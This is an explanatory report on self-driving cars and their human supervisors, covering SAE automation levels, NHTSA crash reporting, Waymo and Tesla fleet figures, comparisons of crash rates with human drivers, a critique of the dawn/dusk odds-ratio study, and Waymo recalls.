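# Self-driving cars that need supervision: where they fail and whether human safety drivers catch the failures

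## Self-driving cars on public roads and the people who supervise them

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches without a person's hands or feet on the controls. The term covers two kinds of product. Robotaxis and test vehicles have an automated driving system, which is hardware and software that does all the driving within stated limits. Private cars more often have driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the person at the wheel must watch the road and remains responsible. Both kinds now operate on public roads in the United States, China and parts of Europe.

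Many of these cars rely on a person to correct the software when it goes wrong. That person may be a paid employee in the car, the car's owner or a remote worker. Safety then depends on how often the software makes a dangerous error and on the share of those errors that the person corrects in time, called the catch rate. If the software makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the supervisor catches nine in ten, an uncaught error occurs about once every 100,000 miles, compared with once every 20,000 miles if the supervisor catches only half.

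### How the software drives, and where

Most automated driving systems divide the work into perception, prediction and planning. Perception software uses data from cameras, and usually also radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), to locate the car and track the positions and speeds of objects around it. Prediction software estimates where each object could be over the next few seconds. Planning software then picks a path and a speed that keep clear of those possible positions and comply with traffic rules, and sends commands to the steering and brakes. The system repeats this cycle many times a second. Some developers, including Tesla, have replaced much of this chain with neural networks that learn to turn camera images into driving commands, but these systems must still perform all three tasks.

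An error in one stage of the software carries into the next. If perception misses a pedestrian, the planner computes a smooth path as if the pedestrian were not there, and nothing in the software triggers an alarm. An automation error that comes with no warning to the supervisor is called a silent failure. A blocked camera or a dead sensor is easier to deal with, because the system can detect the fault, sound an alert and hand over control or pull over. In a silent failure, the supervisor has only the view through the windscreen to rely on.

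A disengagement is a switch from automated to manual driving, started by the system or by the person. A silent failure that the supervisor notices normally ends in a disengagement, but one that the supervisor misses may not. Safety drivers also disengage for reasons that have little to do with danger, such as caution near a school or the end of a shift.

Engineers build and test each system for an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times of day in which it is supposed to work. A good record inside that domain is weak evidence about driving outside it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) considers this problem for insurers, who must set a premium when a robotaxi company enters a new city. More than 90% of the roughly 116 million driverless miles in Jang's data, all driven by the robotaxi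 company Waymo, were in three metropolitan areas. A new city has different intersections, pedestrian numbers and signal timing. Each software release also changes the driving system, so last year's record partly reflects software that is no longer in use. Jang suggests that software trained mostly on Phoenix streets may do worse at first in San Francisco's denser grid, but the paper offers this as a reason for its statistical model, not as a measured result.

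Domains can shrink as well as grow. Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways from 2021 to 2024, the years that *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) studied for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. The company later added freeways. In November 2026 it paused freeway driving in all its US markets after California barred it from state freeways, where its cars had entered active construction zones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. Anyone quoting a safety figure for Waymo therefore needs to know which roads it covers.

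### Who must step in, and how fast

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopts the scale in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which is the source for most of the rows below.

| SAE level | What the system does | What the person must do |
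|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained steering or speed control | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Drive, with full attention |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together in some circumstances | Stay fully and continuously engaged in driving |
| 3 | Does the whole driving task in some circumstances | Be ready to take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does the whole driving task within a limited domain | Nothing inside that domain |
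| 5 | Does the whole driving task everywhere | Nothing |

Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, and the robotaxis discussed here are Level 4. The level describes the product the developer is trying to build. The regulator counts a prototype as an automated driving system if the finished version is meant to be one, whether or not a safety operator is on board, so a Level 4 test car that needs frequent human intervention is still Level 4. Because the level alone reveals little about what a person in or near the car is doing on a given day, it helps to distinguish four working arrangements.

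In driverless operation, the vehicle has no human driver or safety driver. Passengers have no duty to watch the road, and in some vehicles they cannot steer. If the software has a problem, it must bring the car to a safe state without help from anyone inside, usually by stopping. Teoh and colleagues prefer "driverless operation" to Waymo's term, "rider only", because the cars carry no rider for many of the miles.

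A safety driver is paid to sit in the vehicle, watch the automated driving system and intervene when needed. Companies also use the terms safety operator, vehicle operator and safety monitor. The system may make a mistake without warning, so the safety driver has to see the hazard, realise that the car is not responding to it, and act. At 40 mph a car covers nearly 60 feet every second, so the safety driver often has time for one correct reaction but not to hesitate first.

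The owner of a car with driver assistance faces the same time pressure as a safety driver and has much the same watching task. But an employer can select safety drivers, train them, limit their hours and film them at work, while the owner chose the car, may have read little about it, and might be driving home tired. The law and the SAE scale also treat the owner as the driver and the software as assistance. Applying findings about one group to the other therefore requires an argument, even where the two groups do similar things.

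Remote workers fall into two groups. A remote assistant answers the car's questions or suggests a path while the car keeps driving itself. The assistant usually has seconds or minutes to respond, because the car can slow down or wait, but is a poor defence against problems the car has not noticed, because the car does not ask about them. A remote driver steers, accelerates and brakes the car directly over a wireless link. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* explained in May 2026 that remote workers at most robotaxi companies advise the software, whereas Tesla also lets its remote operators drive. "Driverless" in company statistics therefore means that nobody was driving from inside the car, which could still have had any amount of remote help.

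### Fleets at the end of 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs the largest driverless service in the United States. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), citing the news site Semafor, reports that it had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and was aiming for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Counts of the places it serves depend on the unit used. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) lists 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September, while *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (UA.News, 2026) reports 15 cities in eight states that month, with more than half a million paid rides a week.

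Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and were adding about 50 million each quarter, according to company figures reported in El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, the total would reach roughly 370 million by the end of December. In all of 2024, Waymo's driverless cars covered about 39 million miles across Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Using state data, Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, and that it drives nearly half of its miles there without a passenger.

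Waymo still uses safety drivers. It sends cars with people at the wheel into new cities for mapping and testing, and it plans to do the same abroad before opening in Madrid in 2027. Waymo publishes mileage only for driverless operation, so outsiders can compute a crash rate for its driverless cars but not for its supervised ones, which makes it hard to measure what supervision adds.

Tesla's newer robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025 with safety monitors aboard. Tesla counts miles without any safety employee in the car from 22 January 2026, but the changeover in Austin seems to have been gradual. On 20 August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported only that the fleet appeared to be running without supervision. Unsupervised rides began in Dallas and Houston in April and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to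 The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026). Tesla must still keep a safety driver at the wheel in the San Francisco Bay Area, and TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026) gives this as the reason Tesla leaves the area out of its driverless totals.

Those totals come from a safety report that Tesla first published in October. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) relayed the report's count of 3.1 million driverless miles up to 18 October, more than two thirds of them in Austin. About 862,000 miles were at night and 113,000 in rain. The rain mileage is under 4% of the total, so the record provides little evidence yet about wet roads.

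On 2 December Tesla announced a much larger figure, 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not make clear whether this included supervised miles or earlier test miles. There is some reason to suspect that it did, because the live counter on Tesla's page stood at about 3.6 million on 25 October. To reach 10 million on driverless miles alone, the fleet would have had to drive 6.4 million miles in five and a half weeks, well over the total for the preceding nine months. The fleet was growing fast enough that one cannot rule this out, but until Tesla breaks the number down, the October figure is the safer one for driverless operation.

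Fleet size is uncertain for a similar reason. Teslarati's *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reported that the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles and 1,321 Waymo vehicles on 17 November, but a listed car is not necessarily carrying passengers or even in service.

Slightly over half of Tesla's registered Texas vehicles were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The model began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September and opened to the public in Dallas on 19 November, and Tesla had invited selected customers to buy one for personal use, with deliveries planned for December (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026). These buyers will not be able to supervise the car from inside. Federal safety standards generally require the controls that the Cybercab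 lacks. When service began, Tesla had announced no exemption and appeared to rely on its own certification that the car complies, which US law allows before any regulator checks (Stanciuc, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla's Cybercab rollout*, 2026). NHTSA then sent Tesla 21 requests about that certification, with answers due by 30 October (苏, *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, 2026).

Tesla's product for owners, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is driver assistance despite its name, and the driver must supervise it constantly. It had 1.74 million active paying users in the third quarter of 2026. According to ClubAlfa's *Tesla consegna 486.532 auto nel terzo trimestre, ma l'utile crolla del 43%* (2026), this includes monthly subscribers and people who bought the feature outright, but not free trials. In the European Union, it was available in nine countries and had more than 100,000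 users in total. Tesla has agreed to call it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Robotaxi fleets have only a few thousand cars, so the typical person supervising a self-driving car is an owner whom nobody pays or trains to do it.

Other companies also run self-driving vehicles on public roads, though the figures for them are older. Zoox, an Amazon company, opened driverless rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, in a vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. Avride, which grew out of the self-driving group at the Russian internet company Yandex, began carrying Uber passengers in Dallas in December 2025 with a safety operator on board. In China, the internet company Baidu reported more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week on its Apollo Go service at the end of October 2025, comparable to Waymo at the time. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide were running driverless taxis in Beijing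 and Guangzhou. In Europe, Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA was testing automated electric vans with safety drivers in Hamburg in 2025.

### What companies must report

No national rule in the United States requires companies to publish the mileage of their automated cars, but NHTSA's Standing General Order requires the manufacturers, developers and operators named in it to report crashes. NHTSA issued the order in 2021 to learn quickly of crashes that might point to a safety defect, and has amended it three times. The current version was issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

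The order covers a crash if an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was engaged at any moment from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The company has five days from receiving notice to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or any vehicle struck a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle was towed away. The company must report less serious crashes of automated driving systems monthly if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000, and in certain circumstances below that sum, for example when the automated car was the only vehicle involved. Level 2 systems have no monthly report, so a private car on driver assistance can do $1,500 of damage to a parked car without the company having to report it.

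A 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold. Before then, companies operating automated driving systems had to report any physical contact, and Teoh and colleagues mention one report of a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The amendment also ended most duplicate reporting of the same crash by several companies. A drop in reports after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rules, even if the number of crashes did not change.

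Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three crash report fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. These fields would be the most useful for finding out where the software fails and how the supervisor responded. Tesla asked for such redactions until 2026, when its narratives became public. Even an unredacted report can be vague about supervision. Teoh and colleagues point out that the operator-type field's value for remote personnel does not distinguish a remote driver from a remote assistant.

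NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* advises against ranking companies by their number of crash reports, for several reasons. The most basic is that companies need not submit the number of vehicles they operate or the miles these cover, so a company may file more reports simply because it drives more. Companies also differ in how well they detect crashes, which makes those with better data look worse. A robotaxi operator receives detailed data from its own cars almost at once, whereas a carmaker whose vehicles transmit little may hear of a crash only if the owner calls and mentions that driver assistance was on. Some crashes are also reported more than once. When Teoh and colleagues cleaned the Level 4 reports from July 2021 to December 2024, they reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, about a quarter of which happened off public roads, involved a car being driven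 manually, or were not really crashes.

The federal data also can't be used to calculate how often safety drivers prevent crashes, and better data cleaning would not change this. The 30-second window captures crashes in which a safety driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment and failed, and Teoh and colleagues rightly counted these as crashes of the automated system. But the order defines a crash as a physical impact, so when a safety driver brakes in time, there is nothing to report.

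## Crash statistics: where automated cars do better and worse than human drivers

Researchers compare automated cars with human drivers by crash rate and by crash composition. Crash rate is the number of crashes per mile driven, so it shows whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do. Crash composition is the share of crashes that belong to each type, and it can be calculated without mileage data. For any type of crash, the ratio of the fleet's rate to the human rate equals the ratio of their shares multiplied by the ratio of their overall crash rates. If a fleet's overall crash rate is a third of the human rate, for example, a type of crash would have to make up more than three times the human share before the fleet had a higher rate of that type than people do. A high share of crashes in one setting is therefore a reason to look more closely at it, but does not show that the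 cars are more dangerous there than human drivers.

Waymo is the only operator with a long driverless record that publishes its mileage in enough detail to calculate a crash rate. The best evidence therefore covers only Waymo's cars, operating without a safety driver. Studies that include other companies have had to compare the mix of crash types instead of crash rates.

### Waymo's crash rate in the insurance institute's study

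Any comparison of crash rates has to account for unequal reporting. The companies report even slight contacts, while people fail to report more than half of all crashes to the police and about a third of crashes with injuries. To adjust for this, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' crash narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name. Because this test is based on how people behave rather than what the law requires, it accounts for both the damage threshold for reporting and people's tendency not to report crashes.

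The three researchers treated any airbag deployment as reportable. They usually did not count a crash as reportable just because someone complained of pain but then left the scene, or because a vehicle was towed, since a light bump can disable a roof sensor and leave an otherwise undamaged robotaxi unable to drive. If two of the three agreed on a case, their answer stood, and they discussed the rest. They counted "maybe" answers as reportable, which raises the automated cars' crash rate. Of 736 usable crashes across all companies, they counted 159 (22%) as reportable. As a check, they looked for mentions of police in the federal reports and found them in 16% of the crashes coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes".

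Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. Both rates exclude freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Coders judged which Waymo incidents were serious enough to be reportable. This judgment is subjective, but only a large error would overturn the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. To reach that number, the coders would have had to wrongly dismiss 139 of the 308 driverless incidents they judged too minor, or nearly half.

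The results by crash type are less certain, because some types had only a handful of cases. A ratio below 1 favours Waymo.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate divided by human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Waymo car hit another from behind | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Waymo car was hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
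| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.23 (0.12–0.45) |
| Head-on | 3 | 0.45 (0.14–1.38) |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Motorcyclist | 1 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

The rows for rear-end crashes cover collisions between two vehicles. Teoh and colleagues report that Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower than the human rate, but the interval for the ratio of the two rates reaches just past 1, so chance could account for the difference. The cyclist figure is based on three Waymo crashes, compared with 2.5 expected at the human rate over the same distance. The study covered too few miles to show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers in crashes with cyclists, pedestrians or motorcyclists.

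Waymo's advantage also varied by city. Its crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% above the human rate, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles.

### Eleven crash types over a longer distance

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. The researchers sorted crashes into eleven groups and built a human benchmark from police reports and state mileage data. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Injury crashes were also significantly less frequent than the benchmark for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, single vehicles, lateral collisions (sideswipes and lane changes) and secondary crashes, which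 follow from an earlier collision. Rates for front-to-rear collisions, collisions between vehicles travelling in opposite directions, backing crashes and the remaining miscellaneous crashes were not significantly better or worse than the benchmark.

On its safety data page, Waymo applies the same methods to nearly five times as many miles, the 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Compared with its human benchmark, it reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The page gives the following counts of injury crashes by type.

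| Crash type | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's actual count | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Lateral | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

With the extra miles, the reduction in front-to-rear crashes has become statistically significant, and the doubt that three crashes had raised about cyclists has largely gone. Chance could still explain the lower numbers of head-on collisions with an airbag deployment (9, compared with an expected 13) and secondary crashes with an airbag deployment (19, compared with an expected 30). The reduction in secondary crashes with injuries, however, is significant.

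Front-to-rear collisions account for about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the injury crashes expected at the human rate. In most of them, another driver probably hits the Waymo car, since the earlier finding was 13 such crashes and two in which the Waymo car hit another vehicle. Robotaxis may contribute to these collisions by braking abruptly, though the counts can neither confirm nor rule this out. The total is still below the human level.

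A company's own safety statistics deserve caution, but outsiders can check Waymo's crash count because it takes the crashes from federal reports and publishes the case numbers. The human benchmark depends more on judgment. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Most of the rest probably comes from geography. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense, more crash-prone streets where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, and Teoh and colleagues' figures, from an earlier period, imply 76% fewer. Waymo does much better than human drivers by either estimate,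 but the size of its advantage in the city depends heavily on the benchmark.

Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, since nobody inside can get hurt. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the institute's study, 31 involved an empty car, and 25 of those caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen about as much as injury crashes. This is a good argument that empty cars explain only part of the reduction in injury crashes.

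Both studies compare automated cars with the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, texting or speeding. An automated car could do better than the average for every crash type and still make mistakes that a sober, attentive driver would avoid. Nobody has good mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone, so crash rates cannot yet show how automated cars compare with them.

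### The dawn and dusk finding

Automated cars may do worse than human drivers at dawn or dusk and when turning. The widely cited *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) reports odds ratios of 5.25 and 1.98 for these two situations. The full dataset covers 2,100 crashes of cars with automation (1,099 with Level 4 systems and 1,001 with Level 2) and about 35,100 crashes of human-driven cars from California police records, but the two odds ratios come from a smaller set of 548 Level 4 crashes in California.

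Abdel-Aty and Ding ran a case-control study comparing crashes of automated cars (the cases) with crashes of human-driven cars (the controls). They matched each automated-car crash with five crashes of human-driven cars at the same location or, if there were too few, at similar intersections or streets within five miles. They also matched on road type and controlled for day of the week and time of day. This produced 548 groups of six crashes.

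Conditional logistic regression then estimates which features distinguish the automated crash from the five human crashes in its group. Each crash gets a score, exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …), where x is 1 if the crash has a feature such as rain and 0 if it does not. Within a group, the model works out the probability that a particular crash is the automated one as follows:

probability = that crash's score ÷ the sum of all six scores

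The software calculates the β values that make the observed pattern most probable, and exp(β) is the odds ratio for a feature. For dawn or dusk, β was 1.658, so the odds ratio was 5.25 (95% interval 2.55 to 10.79). A group whose six crashes all happened in the same light adds nothing to this estimate.

Because every observation is a crash, the odds ratio does not mean that automated cars are 5.25 times as likely as people to crash at dusk, although the paper's abstract reads that way. It combines two things:

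odds ratio = (relative risk at dawn or dusk ÷ relative risk in other light) × (relative mileage at dawn or dusk ÷ relative mileage in other light)

"Relative" here means automated cars compared with human-driven cars. If the automated fleets did twice as large a share of their driving at dusk as the surrounding traffic did, that difference would account for a factor of two in the 5.25. Abdel-Aty and Ding had no mileage by light condition, so they could not separate this effect from a difference in crash risk per mile. Even with equal shares of mileage, the 5.25 would only show how much worse automated cars do at dusk than in other light, relative to human drivers. For example, a fleet with a third of the human crash rate in daylight would have about 1.75 times the human rate at dusk.

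In the raw data, however, dawn and dusk accounted for a smaller share of crashes of cars with automation (3.5%) than of human-driven cars (4.9%), a crude odds ratio of about 0.70. The 3.5% combines Level 4 test cars and robotaxis with private cars using driver assistance. For the 548 matched Level 4 crashes, the supplement to Abdel-Aty and Ding gives a share of 2.55%, or about 14 crashes, which lowers the crude odds ratio to about 0.51.

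Matching can reverse the result of a comparison if the two groups drive at different times. In the invented numerical example below, all dusk crashes happen between 5 pm and 8 pm.

| | Automated cars | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Crashes between 5 pm and 8 pm | 60 | 200 |
| Crashes at dusk | 35 | 49 |
| Dusk share of all crashes | 3.5% | 4.9% |
| Dusk share of crashes between 5 pm and 8 pm | 58% | 25% |

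In this example, a smaller share of crashes happen at dusk for automated cars than for human drivers across the whole day, mainly because automated cars have few crashes in the early evening. Within the early evening, the odds that a crash happened at dusk are 35 to 25 for automated cars and 49 to 151 for human drivers, an odds ratio of about 4.3. Something similar may have happened in California. In the supplement, 76% of the matched automated crashes happened in daylight, against 67% of human crashes, which would be expected if many test cars ran during office hours.

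Matching closely on time of day, however, can confuse the effect of dusk with the effect of the time of year. At 6 pm in San Francisco it is light in June, dark in December and dusk for a few weeks in between. If the time bands are narrow, comparing dusk with other light largely means comparing different weeks of the year, and a fleet that tested heavily in the dusk weeks would appear to do worse at dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding do not say how wide their time bands are.

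Matching may not be the whole explanation either. The two researchers also ran an unmatched model on the full data and report that the dawn and dusk coefficient was again positive, but they do not print the results. The effect may be real, or the other variables in the models may produce it. The matched model adjusts for crash type and injury severity, which are consequences of a crash, and adjusting for consequences can distort the other estimates. At least one other result also changes direction in the model. Cars entering a traffic lane account for 9.0% of the matched automated crashes and 3.0% of human crashes, a crude odds ratio of about 3.2, but the model's estimate is 0.27.

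Some of the published numbers are also hard to reconcile. The supplement lists 0.18% of the 548 automated cases as fatal, which is one crash. One crash is too few to support the model's odds ratio for fatal crashes of 0.097 with an interval as narrow as 0.057 to 0.164. Either the summary table describes a somewhat different set of crashes or the model's intervals are too narrow. Either way, the interval around 5.25 is less trustworthy. The supplement also understates California's human crash rate, listing 0.05 per million miles when its own totals give about 0.5.

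Some of the crashes counted as automated happened while a person was driving. Among rear-end crashes in which the Level 4 car hit a human-driven vehicle, 72% occurred in manual mode. Nobody has reported how many of the 14 dawn and dusk crashes were in manual mode, and reclassifying a few as human-driven would change the estimate noticeably.

Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that automated cars may do worse at dawn and dusk because low sun can dazzle cameras and long shadows can confuse detection software. This is plausible, but they did not examine what the sensors recorded. Their result is a reason to collect mileage by light condition, but it is too fragile to establish that automated cars drive worse than people at dusk. The institute's study cannot settle the question because it counts dawn and dusk as daylight. It found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of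 human drivers' crashes, but a taxi fleet may work more at night. Nobody has the mileage by light condition for either comparison.

### Turning, and turning across traffic

The turning result is based on more cases. About 59 of the 548 automated-car crashes, or 10.8%, involved a turning car, compared with 10.5% of crashes with human drivers. These shares are almost equal and, as with dusk, the difference appears only after matching and adjustment. The model's odds ratio is 1.99 (1.98 in the abstract), with an interval of 1.42 to 2.78.

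The two sets of records may also describe different vehicles in a crash. According to the supplement, the car was stopped before 16.5% of the matched automated crashes but only 0.16% of the human ones. The human figure is hard to believe if it covers every human-driven car involved, because about 45% of the human crashes were rear-end collisions, in which the car in front is often standing still. The police records probably describe the vehicle that hit the other, while the company reports always describe the automated car, even when it was the one hit. If so, the analysis compares what automated cars were doing when they crashed, often because another vehicle hit them, with what human drivers were doing when they caused a crash.

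Jang (2026), in the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found what looks like the opposite. Jang compared 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, 79% of them Waymo's, with a national sample of police-reported human crashes. Turn-across-path crashes, in which one vehicle turns across the path of another, typically turning left in front of oncoming traffic, had a share among driverless crashes that was 0.23 to 0.46 times their share among human crashes. The ratio varied with the method used to exclude minor incidents. Some methods used injuries, tows and airbags, and others used a reasonable-person test like the institute's. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also lower, at 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

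If Waymo's overall crash rate is about 0.32 times the human rate, a share ratio of 0.23 to 0.46 implies that turn-across-path crashes occur at roughly 7% to 15% of the human rate. This estimate is rough because Jang includes other companies and uses a national benchmark, but it agrees reasonably well with the 96% reduction that Waymo reports for injury crashes at intersections.

Jang's finding does not directly refute Abdel-Aty and Ding's turning result, because the two papers count different crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding count any crash in which the automated car was turning left or right, or waiting in an intersection to turn. Jang counts crashes in which either vehicle turned across the other's path, even if the robotaxi was going straight and a person turned in front of it. If a robotaxi hesitates in the middle of a right turn and the driver behind runs into it, Abdel-Aty and Ding would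 count a turning crash, whereas Jang would count a rear-end crash. Abdel-Aty and Ding mention this kind of overcaution as a possible cause of their result, so both findings could be true. The papers also cover different cars, since Jang's driverless sample has nobody at the wheel, while the earlier California data include test cars with safety drivers and cars under manual control.

Most of the weaknesses in Jang's figures come from using a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the narratives. The model assigned the right crash type in 74% of the cases that Jang could check against coded fields in the federal reports. Jang could not check the turn-across-path crashes, because those fields do not record which way each vehicle was heading. Jang reasons that if the model never applied the turn-across-path label wrongly, it would have to miss more than half of the real crashes of that type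 for its errors to explain the whole gap.

A second test, which doesn't use the model, sets an upper limit by counting every crash with another motor vehicle in which either vehicle was making a left turn or a U-turn as a turn-across-path crash. In the comparisons with unweighted national data, the driverless share is still only 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share. When Jang reweights the human crashes to resemble the places where driverless cars operate, the upper limit rises to 1.24 times, so the finding in that comparison depends on the model having classified the narratives correctly.

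The companies supply the narratives, and their wording affected the coding. The language model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the coded contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle. Jang therefore used the coded fields to study rear-end crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 0.12 times as often as they were hit from behind (interval 0.05 to 0.23), while the ratio for human drivers is 1. This supports the institute's finding that Waymo cars seldom run into the vehicle ahead.

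Jang also tested whether hard braking was inflating the number of times driverless cars were hit. The driverless cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, and Jang takes this as a sign that hard braking was not inflating the number. The test is weak, because a car hit while still braking hard is not yet stationary.

### Settings and operators without a usable crash rate

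The rate comparisons apply to Waymo's driverless cars on surface streets, mainly in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, with less driving in Austin and Atlanta. The cars have far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver at intersections, with pedestrians and cyclists, and where no other vehicle is involved. They are not significantly worse than the human benchmark for any crash type in either rate study. The smallest improvements are in crashes where the car is hit from behind, head-on crashes and secondary crashes, which depend heavily on other drivers' actions.

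Waymo still has too few freeway miles for a comparison. Its current cities get almost no snow, and only two of the 64 crashes in the institute's study happened on wet roads. Waymo cannot adjust its benchmark for the time of day because the state mileage data are annual averages. Deaths are also too rare for a reliable comparison. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, so one or two more or fewer would substantially change the comparison. Waymo does not yet report a separate comparison for fatal crashes.

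There is much less evidence for other operators. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had 41 driverless crashes that passed the reasonable-person test before it stopped driverless operation in October 2023. The researchers judged that Cruise's car was or may have been the main contributor in nine of them, compared with ten of 64 for Waymo. These numbers are too small to show a difference, and the researchers could not calculate a rate for Cruise because they had no usable mileage data. Tesla's robotaxis appeared too late for the institute's study. Abdel-Aty and Ding included private cars with driver assistance in their raw totals but not in their matched analysis, so neither odds ratio applies to owners supervising their cars.

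Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a collision. These figures may not include a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus while children are crossing, or one that drives into floodwater and stalls.

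## Defect investigations: road settings that driverless cars have handled badly

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026. That month, the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that the cars' crash rate per million miles was falling. Both can be true because a fleet that rarely crashes can still keep making the same mistake.

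NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks into these mistakes. A case may begin with a news report or the company's own crash report. Investigators send the company written questions, and if the company or the regulator concludes that there is a safety defect, the company files a recall. Waymo owns the cars it recalls, so it can update their software itself, and it has often finished doing so before filing.

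In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), part of a case about school buses, investigators asked Waymo for video from 30 seconds before each violation, the software version, any exchange with remote assistants and an explanation of the software's decisions. Such evidence can establish that a fault exists, what causes it and whether it comes back after a fix. The investigators also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. That count is needed to calculate a failure rate, and comparing the rate with that of human drivers requires the same count for them. Waymo's recall reports contain neither count. The number of known events also depends on whether anyone outside the company records them. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, but a robotaxi that enters a closed lane at night may leave no outside record.

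Nearly all the detailed files on driverless cars concern Waymo. NHTSA's inquiry into how Tesla's cars handle glare, dust and fog concerns driver assistance, which owners supervise. The table lists Waymo's recalls from 2024 to 2026. The first three rows come from KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes*. The vehicle count in the last two rows comes from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an account of the filings on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies.

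| Filed | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Wrong prediction of how a towed vehicle would move |
| 2024 | more than 670 | Collision with a wooden utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on while a school bus still showed its stop signals |
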